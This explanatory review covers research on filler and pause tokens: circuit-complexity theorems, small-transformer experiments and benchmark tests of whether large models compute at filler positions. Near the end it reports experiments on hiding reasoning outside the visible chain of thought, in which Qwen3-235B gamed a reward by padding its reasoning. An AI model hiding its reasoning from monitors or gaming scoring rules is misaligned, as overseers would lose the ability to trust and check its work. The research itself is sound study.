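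The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the substance of the result lies in its assumptions. Real attention layers have many heads, and real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so one position can probably do several operations. Goyal and colleagues also note that if a hidden state could carry more results, a deeper network could spread the operations over about N/n layers without any pauses. Pauses would then reduce the number of layers needed, but they would not be the only way to do the task.

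More general theorems do not rely on the rule of one operation per position. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) let the length of a hidden state grow in proportion to log n, which is enough to tell n positions apart. If each number has a constant number of bits, transformers with polynomially many pauses can compute exactly the functions in AC0. If the number of bits grows with log n, they can compute exactly those in TC0. Both results hold with or without a causal mask.

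The proof shows how to build a transformer that simulates any given circuit. Each pause represents one gate or one wire, and its position encoding records what that gate or wire connects to. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. The first copies the values of earlier gates onto the wires, and the second adds them up at the next gates, where the feedforward network applies the threshold. In this construction, the position encodings contain the whole algorithm. London and Kanade require only that a simple program, using memory proportional to log n, could generate the encodings and the weights. A trained model would have to learn an equivalent arrangement from data.

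The word "strictly" in London and Kanade's title applies only to constant precision. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate a transformer without pauses, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits, so the transformer cannot solve them. This proof allows an unrelated network for each input length. When one program has to generate all the networks, they can prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pauses. With log n bits of precision they prove no gap, because nobody had proved the necessary lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits.

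It isn't obvious which level of precision describes real models. They store numbers in a fixed format, which is strictly constant precision, but this only becomes a serious limit when inputs are very long or the format is very coarse. London and Kanade therefore treated their own small networks as having log n bits of precision.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) reaches the same TC0 result under the stricter condition that one set of weights must work for every input length. The transformers have no position encodings, since the network can work out positions from a causal mask and a marker at the start of the text. Numbers have about log n bits for an input of length n. Attention is idealised so that each head attends only to the highest-scoring positions and averages them equally when they tie. Ordinary attention can approximate this at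 any given length, but the approximation breaks down as inputs get longer.

Their proof uses logical formulas instead of gates. For example, a formula might be "there is an item i such that, for every item j, some condition holds". If the formula has k variables, nᵏ positions can store whether the condition holds for each choice of their values. To evaluate "there is an i", each position averages the stored truth values over all n choices of i. If the condition holds for c of them, the average is c/n, so the network checks whether it exceeds 1/(2n). For "every j", it checks whether the average exceeds (2n − 1)/(2n). The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, not on n. Adding the quantifier "for most pairs" extends the formulas from AC0 to TC0.

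Merrill and Sabharwal also show that extra positions can make up for the causal mask. For an input of n tokens, they add n positions per layer to serve as a new copy of the sequence, and each copy attends to the previous one. A four-layer model with a hundred input tokens would need 400 extra positions.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, asked which of all these assumptions matter. They define the volume of a model as the length of its hidden states times the number of bits per number, and require it to grow at least as fast as log n. Given that and polynomially many added positions, only precision and depth make a difference:

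| Bits per number | Fixed number of layers | A block of layers repeated about logᵈ n times |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | ACᵈ |
| About log n, or more | TC0 | TCᵈ |

ACᵈ and TCᵈ are the versions of AC0 and TC0 in which circuit depth can grow in proportion to logᵈ n. Using longer hidden states or more than about log n bits of precision does not enlarge the classes in the table. Idealised attention and ordinary attention give the same classes. The table describes models with fixed-point numbers, and Svete and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that most real models use.

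As of 2026, it was still a conjecture that a transformer without padding can't compute all of AC0 or TC0 if its volume grows only as fast as log n, so the need for extra positions was partly unproven. The theorems also don't give the smallest number of positions that a particular problem needs.

### Adding depth as well as positions

Extra positions can't replace layers because they leave depth unchanged. London and Kanade prove this for constant-precision transformers by showing that, for any number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can compute more, even if both can use polynomially many pauses.

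The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when depth grows too. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the TCᵈ entry for a padded model that repeats a block of its layers about logᵈ n times. Even with d = 1, such a model can solve problems that theorists believe are outside TC0, including whether two points in a network are connected. Once the model has found which points are within m steps of each other, one more round can find those within 2m steps by joining two of the routes already found, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 steps. A construction that Merrill and Sabharwal use for this problem needs about n³ added positions as well as the repeated layers.

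As d increases, looped and padded transformers approach NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth bounded by a fixed power of log n. Chain of thought with polynomially many written steps reaches P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P is larger than NC, because some problems seem to require sequential steps. If so, chain of thought can solve problems that padding with this much looping can't.

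Saunshi and colleagues (2025) built a looped transformer that reproduces m steps of chain of thought in m loops. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looped Transformers* that this construction also uses m added positions, longer hidden states and more attention heads, so the result doesn't come from the extra depth of looping alone.

### Dots in place of a worked solution

The theorems don't show whether a real network will learn these methods. Pfau and colleagues trained a Llama-type transformer from scratch on 3SUM. The model had 34 million parameters, four layers and hidden states of 384 numbers. Each item had three digits. Half of the 10 million training examples contained a written solution that listed the pair sums, as in the table of six dots, and the other half had dots in place of the solution. At test time, the model was given only dots in place of the solution.

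With lists of six items, the model could learn the task with or without dots, but the gap in accuracy grew as the lists got longer. At twelve items, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, which was close to guessing. The models without dots trained for five times as many passes through the data, so too little training probably doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

The comparison is imperfect because the models without dots had trained only on questions and answers, while the others had also trained on written solutions. Pfau and colleagues partly addressed this in a second set of tests, on lists of eight items, where the baseline model had also trained on written solutions of another kind. The dots still helped, but only when each item had at least six digits. With ten items, three digits were enough. Because even a four-layer model needed fairly complex inputs before dots helped,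 Pfau and colleagues expected no benefit for large models on tasks such as adding integers.

A score of 66% also doesn't prove that four layers can't solve 3SUM at this length without dots. Pfau and colleagues mention a theoretical limit for a 10-million-parameter transformer, but it takes effect only at around 10,000 items. They consider that limit too loose to be realistic, but it doesn't rule out that suitable weights exist and training didn't find them.

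To test whether the hidden states at the dots contained useful results, they took a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, about two for each of the 91 pairs. They then retrained only its last attention layer to answer with some of the dots available. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the proposed method, in which the network has to add each pair only once.

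The retrained layer could have been doing the computation itself, so they ran a control on an easier version of the task, with ten one-digit items, which a model can solve without dots. Accuracy on that version was already 100% with 2% of the dots. The steady rise in accuracy on the harder task therefore suggests that the frozen layers had spread necessary computation across the dots. It doesn't show that each dot held one pair sum, as each does in the worked example.

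Their other task, 2SUM-Transform, tests a different use of extra positions. The model must count the pairs of items that add up to zero, but the digits in the list have been shifted by one of ten sets of offsets, and only the last token of the question identifies which set. The causal mask prevents the item positions from attending to that token, so the model can't undo the shift there. Positions after the question can undo it because they can attend to both the items and the last token. The filler here was the shifted list repeated, with a dot after each item, so it wasn't entirely free of content.

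| What came before the answer | Best accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler provided about nine tenths of the benefit of chain of thought. But these scores come from the best of five runs, and results varied considerably between runs. The score with no added positions also overstates what the models could compute, since they reached 75% within the first pass through the data by learning which answers were common.

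### Failures without the right demonstrations

The 3SUM results depended on training with a particular kind of written solution. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, using lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. Training could reward a correct final answer but could not specify what the network should compute at each dot.

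They also tried demonstrations that solve the problem in sequence. If A in the example were 15 instead of 05, the written solution would start with A, B and C, because their first digits add up to zero modulo 10 (1 + 7 + 2 = 10). It would then add the second digits, get 2, and reject the triple. Next it would try B, C and D, which sum to zero in both digits. Whether a later step is worth doing depends on the result of an earlier one. This resembles how people solve problems, but it doesn't show what six dots should do at the same time.

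Models trained on a mixture of these solutions and dots failed to use the dots in 8 of 9 runs. The model in the ninth run scored above 95% on lists of ten items, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it probably made little use of them. A network with enough positions and layers can therefore train on correct reasoning and still not learn the parallel method.

London and Kanade had the same difficulty with parity. They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads on random strings of 20 to 300 bits, with as many pauses as bits. When training used only the final answer, no version did better than guessing at any length. They then gave the network hints by training it to predict, at pause j, whether the string contained at least j ones, which is what gate j computes in the two-layer threshold circuit.

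With these hints, a model with pauses learned parity. It did better on long strings than a model without a causal mask, which stayed nearly perfect until about 200 bits. An ordinary causal model without pauses had fallen to chance accuracy by 100 bits. Much of the advantage of pauses therefore seems to come from having positions that can attend to the whole string, though pauses also helped beyond that.

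However, the ordinary causal model had to use a different hint. Only its last position can attend to the whole string, so at each bit it learned to predict the parity of the string so far. This hint requires the hard computation at every bit instead of splitting it into easier parts. Pauses made better hints possible, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better hints from the benefit of extra computation.

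### Expressible and learnable

A function is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it. It is learnable in practice if gradient descent finds such a setting from a random start with a reasonable amount of data. The theorems on padding concern only expressibility, and their proofs use weights chosen by hand. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction for parity and notes that some earlier constructions depend on design choices that can't be used when training with standard gradient methods. Even expressibility isn't fully settled, since nobody knew whether a single-layer transformer could compute parity.

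Parity is hard to learn because partial success gives almost no signal. Suppose the answer is the parity of ten of a hundred random bits, and training has to find which ten. The parity of any nine of them matches the answer only half the time, because the tenth bit is random. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and here there are hardly any until all ten bits are in place. Written intermediate steps help because each depends on fewer bits and can be learned separately.

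Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn this hidden version of parity efficiently if their training includes written steps, but their model still had to write the steps when it answered. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn from written steps and then answer without writing them. Training removes the steps one at a time, from the left, until the model answers from the input bits alone.

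This narrows the gap between what a model can express and what it can learn, because the final model computes something that is very hard to learn from answers alone. But the proof makes the task considerably easier by using linear attention and an activation function that already outputs 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The network has to find the relevant bits and add them up, but it doesn't have to learn how to tell odd from even.

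The final model also has no added positions, so the benefit comes entirely from what it saw in training. The mixture of written solutions and dots in the 3SUM experiment may have worked similarly, by teaching the network useful intermediate results that it could then compute without writing them down, but the proof doesn't cover that case. London and Kanade leave open whether gradient descent can, in general, learn every computation that pauses make possible.

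These results led to cautious predictions about language models. Pfau and colleagues expected models to start using filler if ordinary text contains enough problems that can be solved in parallel and also teaches parallel ways of solving them. London and Kanade doubted that it teaches such methods, since most written reasoning proceeds step by step. They concluded that the risk of a model using pauses to hide its reasoning was limited.

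Later results from large models are mixed. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), finetuning the open model Qwen3-235B on filler written by Claude Opus 4.5 didn't teach it to benefit from filler. But *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that, without training, large open models gain from filler on artificial tasks like 3SUM and even on short additions, where Pfau and colleagues had expected no benefit.

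## Filler text in models never trained to use it

### The null results of 2023

Researchers first gave filler to large language models to find out why chain of thought helps. A model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning also gets 100 extra positions, so the benefit might come from the added computation rather than the words. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the reasoning with dots, varying the number from zero to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, and it fell slightly on two, perhaps because the model had seen little text of this kind in training.

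Written reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but by less than 5 points on six of the other seven tasks, and it lowered accuracy on the last. So the experiment shows that dots can't replace written reasoning on AQuA, but a small benefit from dots would have been hard to see on the other tasks.

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had models write the filler themselves, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve, and often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number. The GPT-3 models did not improve on thirteen tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Sachan later thought these tasks were a poor choice because many need steps in sequence.

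GPT-4 was a partial exception. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 points, and a second version of the prompt gave a similar result. The improvement on addition was weak and noisy, and there was no clear benefit on two other mathematical tasks.

### Counting to 300 before the answer

Two years later, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported clear gains in newer models. The prompt instructed the model to reply with only a number and included ten solved problems from the same collection. Greenblatt followed the new problem with the word "Filler" and the numbers from 1 to N, which the prompt described as extra space to process the problem. With Claude models, Greenblatt also supplied the start of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model could not write reasoning first.

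One collection consisted of computer-generated arithmetic with six to eight integers per problem, such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2,034. Five of the six operations have to follow one another, and only the first bracket can be worked out separately.

The other collection had 907 mostly easy competition problems, mainly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (the answer is 105). Greenblatt avoided better-known competitions because Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised them.

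These are the results for Opus 4.5 with different amounts of filler:

| Filler | Arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 1 to 30 | 56.5% | 49.0% |
| 1 to 100 | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| 1 to 300 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 55.5% | 51.5% |
| 1 to 3,000 | not given | 50.2% |

Counting to 30 produced most of the gain, and on arithmetic the gain was smaller with the longest filler than with shorter filler. Written reasoning helps far more. With up to 12,000 tokens of it, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems.

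Greenblatt gave the model the same 907 problems both times, and the gain from 45.2% to 51.0% means it solved about 53 more of them. Greenblatt used a paired test, which measures only how the result on each problem changed, and found that the probability of a gap this large by chance is below one in a million. If the scores had come from two different sets of 907 problems, such a gap would appear by chance about once in 70 tries. The paired test has much less noise because most results didn't change.

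A reader asked whether the prompt, rather than the filler, might have caused the improvement, for instance by signalling that a correct answer mattered more than usual. Greenblatt ran several variations on the competition problems. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the standard prompt, 50.4% when the prompt didn't explain the filler, and 51.1% when it called the numbers distractors. When the prompt mentioned upcoming filler but none followed, the score was 45.8%, about the same as the baseline, so the improvement evidently came from the tokens themselves. Dots and lorem ipsum did about as well as counting in this test, though the next section describes cases where the choice of filler matters a lot.

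### Repeating the question

Greenblatt also tried giving the model several copies of the problem instead of filler. Like filler, copies add positions but no new information. The causal mask stops positions in the first copy from attending to later ones, but every position in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. A gain from copies could come from this second reading as well as from the number of positions.

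The table shows percentage scores for ten of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with both methods. For arithmetic, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, and the problem appeared ten times. For competition problems, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, and the problem appeared five times.

| Model | Arithmetic: neither | Filler | Copies | Competition: neither | Filler | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
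| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 | 46.1 / 47.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
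| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |

(Gemini 3 Pro has two baseline runs on the competition problems, one for each method.)

Filler and copies gave similar gains for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 gained from copies on both collections but had no measurable gain from filler on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 gained from neither method on arithmetic. On the competition problems, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 improved by about two points with filler (p = 0.049 and 0.031). This is weak evidence, because one or two of the 34 filler tests should fall below 0.05 by chance. GPT-4 gained nothing on either collection, so its earlier improvement on GSM8K may have been specific to that benchmark or to the version of the model.

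Gemini 3 Pro had the largest reversal. On arithmetic, filler lowered its accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, while copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. The way accuracy was measured may explain part of the drop. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users turn reasoning off, and Greenblatt's follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), describes a workaround that counts a response as wrong if it contains any reasoning. Some amounts of filler made Gemini models reason much more often. If this happened on the arithmetic problems, the drop would include disqualified responses as well as wrong answers. On the competition problems, the same model gained 7 points from filler.

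Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, could already use copies, improving from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 20.9% to 26.1%. To compare stronger and weaker models, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a good high-school competitor, then calculated the length of problem that each model could solve half the time. For models that could use copies, the copies increased this length by a factor of about 1.3. The estimates are rough, but they suggest a modest and fairly constant benefit.

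Greenblatt did not choose the problems to suit parallel computation, but both collections involve a lot of arithmetic, and the gains on competition problems could come entirely from better arithmetic.

### Questions that need several facts in turn

The follow-up used questions that require recalling one fact to find the next. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, a model must recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt combined ages, atomic numbers, US states and award winners in ways that should be hard to memorise, and designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

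With filler that counted to 300, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on questions with two such steps and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. Claude Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% with two steps, but only from 5% to 7% with three. Every model scored at or near chance on questions with four steps.

Filler can produce these gains even though it adds no serial depth and the second lookup depends on the first. A model with dozens of layers may already have enough depth for two or three lookups but still fail to complete them reliably. Greenblatt likewise thinks filler can help with very sequential problems, within the limit set by the number of layers.

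In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to have trouble combining facts without written reasoning. One question, taken from his forecast, was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini's gain on this question probably overstates the effect. Gemini scored only 36.0% with filler on a set of similar questions, and it often gave invalid responses without filler, so some of the improvement may come from following the format more often.

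Repeating the question can also partly replace solved examples. When asked to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no examples and a single copy of the question. Five copies raised this to 84.7%, nearly the same as the 85.7% it reached with five copies and ten examples. Greenblatt could not explain this result, but it suggests that the copies help partly by making the task clearer, which would not require any new calculation.

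### Open models on shorter calculations

In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested models whose weights are public: DeepSeek V3 and two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 and its successor Kimi K2.5. They used four kinds of question:

- **One fact plus a number:** the age at which Mozart died, plus 93.
- **Two facts added:** the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
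- **A letter in a name:** the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
- **A system of equations:** if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? Here da is 81 and the answer is 164. The list also includes variables that have nothing to do with the answer.

The prompt contained five solved examples with filler, then a new question followed by filler. The table gives accuracy without filler and with one of the better kinds or lengths of filler.

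| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not given | not given |
| Two facts added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| A letter in a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | not given |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2 an easier version of the equations, so its scores on them aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's. Choosing a good filler condition after seeing the results exaggerates the gains a little, but both models improved significantly on the equations at every length tested.

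On two-fact addition, filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right. The net gain was small, so filler must also have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong.

Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks. The causal mask prevents filler positions from attending to a question that comes after them, so this result is expected if the benefit depends on processing the question at the extra positions. It is also evidence against the idea that any longer prompt would improve the answers.

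Kimi K2.5 also benefited when it wrote the filler itself. It followed the required format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% when it counted to 25, compared with 28.7% without filler.

DeepSeek V3 gained from filler here but hardly at all in Greenblatt's tests, perhaps because the problems were different. The prompts are a less likely reason, since both demanded an immediate answer, gave solved examples and put the filler after the question, and Brauer and colleagues got similar results with dots and with counting. Greenblatt's arithmetic problems chain up to seven operations, and one intermediate result in the example above is 1,836. The equations use multiplication by 2 or 3 and small additions, and for one-fact addition Brauer and colleagues removed any fact that the model didn't already know. Extra positions may help only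 when a model can do each step fairly reliably but has trouble combining the steps. A low starting score doesn't in itself prevent gains, since Kimi K2 doubled its accuracy on the equations from 18%. Neither study tested DeepSeek V3 on both sets of problems, so it remains a conjecture that the problems explain the difference.

### Thirteen models on the same problems

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda compared 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026). The three tasks were arithmetic modelled on Greenblatt's, four-digit multiplication, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Most models were already almost perfect at counting, so the comparison covers only the other two tasks. Each model received ten solved examples and filler that counted from 1 to 100.

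| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Filler | Multiplication: no filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
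| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

In the arithmetic column, Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0%, close to Greenblatt's result of 46.8% to 58.7%. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B again showed no clear benefit. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, which fits the conjecture that the type of problem matters more than the model's general ability to use filler.

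The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is unreliable. The asterisks mark models whose providers don't let users supply the start of the reply, so the models could write out reasoning first. Baherwani and colleagues discarded the responses that included reasoning, and the rest probably came from easier problems. They could measure this effect on Opus 4.5. When it wrote freely, it reasoned in 61% of its responses and scored 67.4% on the others. When they supplied the start of the reply, it almost never reasoned and scored 57% to 58%. Opus 4.6 reasoned even more often. Apart from such cases, the paper puts the largest gains at 13 points.

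Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The paper labels its error margins as 95% intervals, but they match one standard error for 1,000 problems, so a true 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Without a paired test, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be chance when accuracy is near 50%. That would include the apparent losses for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 on multiplication.

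These tests have a different problem with GPT-5.5, which answered almost everything correctly without filler and so had little room to improve. Measuring the effect in models this strong requires harder questions.

Baherwani and colleagues also varied the prompt for Opus 4.5, this time using the word "pause" as the filler. Putting the filler after the question raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, or by 9.0 when the prompt didn't mention the filler. Putting it before the question raised accuracy by 1.6 points. On arithmetic, the same filler raised accuracy by 6.7 points when it came after the question and lowered it by 1.6 when it came before.

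In another experiment, a system prompt told the model to multiply as usual but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other products did not fall. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules, based on remainders after division by 3 and 7. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from following the odd-number rule 0% of the time to 98.8%, but its accuracy on the other products fell from 69.4% to 52.1%.

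Filler seems to have changed whether Qwen3-235B followed the instruction more than what it could calculate. A product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, so the last digit of each number is enough to tell whether the product is odd or even, without any multiplication. A model that never replies "N/A" has therefore probably failed to apply the rule. Baherwani and colleagues interpret the result differently, as evidence that filler can serve a hidden goal.

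### Attempts to train the benefit in

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler better. In reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model chose from 17 kinds of filler, wrote the filler itself, and received a reward only if its answer was correct. It soon settled on lists of colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet. Its accuracy without filler or solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%.

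The training improved multiplication, but filler gave no lasting advantage. On 10,000 test problems, the model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when the prompt supplied random numbers, and 73.30% when it wrote random numbers itself. These differences are well within chance. The ranking of other kinds of filler changed. Lorem ipsum raised accuracy by 3.5 points before training but lowered it by 1.6 points afterward, while counting then scored 2.0 points higher than no filler.

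Supervised finetuning on filler from Opus 4.5 also failed. Baherwani and colleagues varied the type of filler, whether training covered the whole response or only the answer, and whether the data included problems that Opus 4.5 had got wrong. In each case, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose as much without filler as with it. The filler text is the same for every problem, so copying it teaches a model nothing about what Opus 4.5 computed at those positions. Pfau and colleagues' small models had the same difficulty with 3SUM when trained only on dots and answers.

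These failures were in one model that had shown little benefit to begin with, and they don't rule out that other kinds of training could work. Goyal and colleagues got gains by including pauses in pretraining, a much larger intervention. How the Claude and Gemini models came to benefit from ordinary filler is still unexplained.

A last set of experiments tested whether Qwen3-235B could learn to work on one question while writing out its reasoning about another. The model received two questions at once and earned a higher reward for answering the second correctly with little visible reasoning about it. It learned other ways to satisfy the scoring rules, such as padding its reasoning about the first question so that the reasoning about the second made up a smaller share. In one version, deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing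 that reasoning with a single random token caused no drop.

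## Whether the gain from filler comes from computation

The claim that models compute at filler positions rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accuracy rises when filler stands between the question and the answer.
2. The filler carries no information about the question.
3. Nothing else that the filler changes explains the rise.
4. So the rise comes from work on the question at the filler positions.

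Filler raises accuracy in the best-controlled experiments, and fixed filler holds no information about the question. The claim that extra computation alone explains the gain has much weaker support. It seems to be true for only some models and tasks.

### A real rise from uninformative text

Only answers in the required format count as correct, so filler can change a score without changing any calculation. In an extreme case from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines. With ten solved examples and no filler, the model got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. With 100 tokens of animal names, fruits or the NATO alphabet as filler, it got none right, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length. Dots and Fibonacci numbers raised its score by about 1.5 points.

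Animal-name filler evidently didn't remove the model's ability to multiply. Filler that makes a model keep to the format more often would likewise look as if it had added computation. The way a provider runs a model also affects its score. Through a commercial service, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems without filler. Supplying the start of the reply removes most of the format problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 still gained about 10 points from filler when this was done.

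The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint about any particular one. Counting to 300 produces many numbers, some of which may happen to be useful, but dots contain no numbers and helped Opus 4.5 about as much in Greenblatt's tests. Filler could still affect how the model approaches the task in general, for instance by prompting it to take care. A model that chooses its own filler could also encode information in the choice, which a fixed sequence prevents.

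### Where the filler stands and what it contains

Filler adds positions, but it also changes the prompt's wording and length, the distance between question and answer, and how the answer position divides its attention. Greenblatt ruled out wording as the explanation for Opus 4.5's gain by testing variations on the prompt.

Filler placed before the question gave no gain to the open models that Brauer and colleagues tested and almost none to Opus 4.5. This fits computation as the explanation and counts against prompt length. It also counts against spare attention, because the answer position can attend to filler before or after the question. Distance could still explain the gain, because only filler after the question separates the answer from the question.

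The gain from filler depends on its content as well as its length. In *Reading Between the Dots*, DeepSeek V3 gained about equally from dots, counting and the alphabet on one-fact addition, but about 10 points less when the numbers or letters were scrambled. One possible reason is that the model also predicts the next token at each filler position, and an unpredictable sequence may interfere with other computation there.

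Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 types of filler on multiplication with Qwen3-235B. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with 100 filler tokens:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Average change | Standard deviation between types | Types that helped | Types that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 12 | 5 |
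| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 8 |

The ranking of the filler types reversed with ten examples. Random numbers and the digits of pi greatly lowered accuracy without examples but were among the best types with ten. The types that had helped most without examples tended to lower accuracy with ten. At another filler length, 13 of the 17 types lowered accuracy without examples, and all 17 raised it with ten.

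Baherwani and colleagues conclude that attention extracts different information from filler depending on what came before it. A simpler explanation for the harm may be that random digits after a multiplication problem look like part of the problem, until ten examples show the model that they aren't. This doesn't explain why the same digits then do better than other filler, but with ten examples the types differed by only about a point. The reversal shows that extra positions alone don't guarantee a gain, but it doesn't show what causes the gain when there is one.

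### Shifted activations and spare attention

Meaningless tokens can also raise accuracy when they come before the question, where the model cannot use them to work on it. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question and let six models write out their solutions. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

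Their explanation starts from the fact that the attention weights at each position add up to 1. The slashes take a small share of attention away from the real text. Their value vectors are nearly identical, so together they add almost the same vector everywhere:

new attention output ≈ λ × old attention output + b

Here λ is a little below 1 and b is the added vector. With this change, fewer activations in the first layer's feedforward network are close to zero and more are large. Shi and colleagues found that digits and mathematical operators have an unusually high share of near-zero activations, and suggest that strengthening these activations improves reasoning.

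To test this, they left out the slashes and pushed near-zero activations outward directly:

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Meaningless tokens | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
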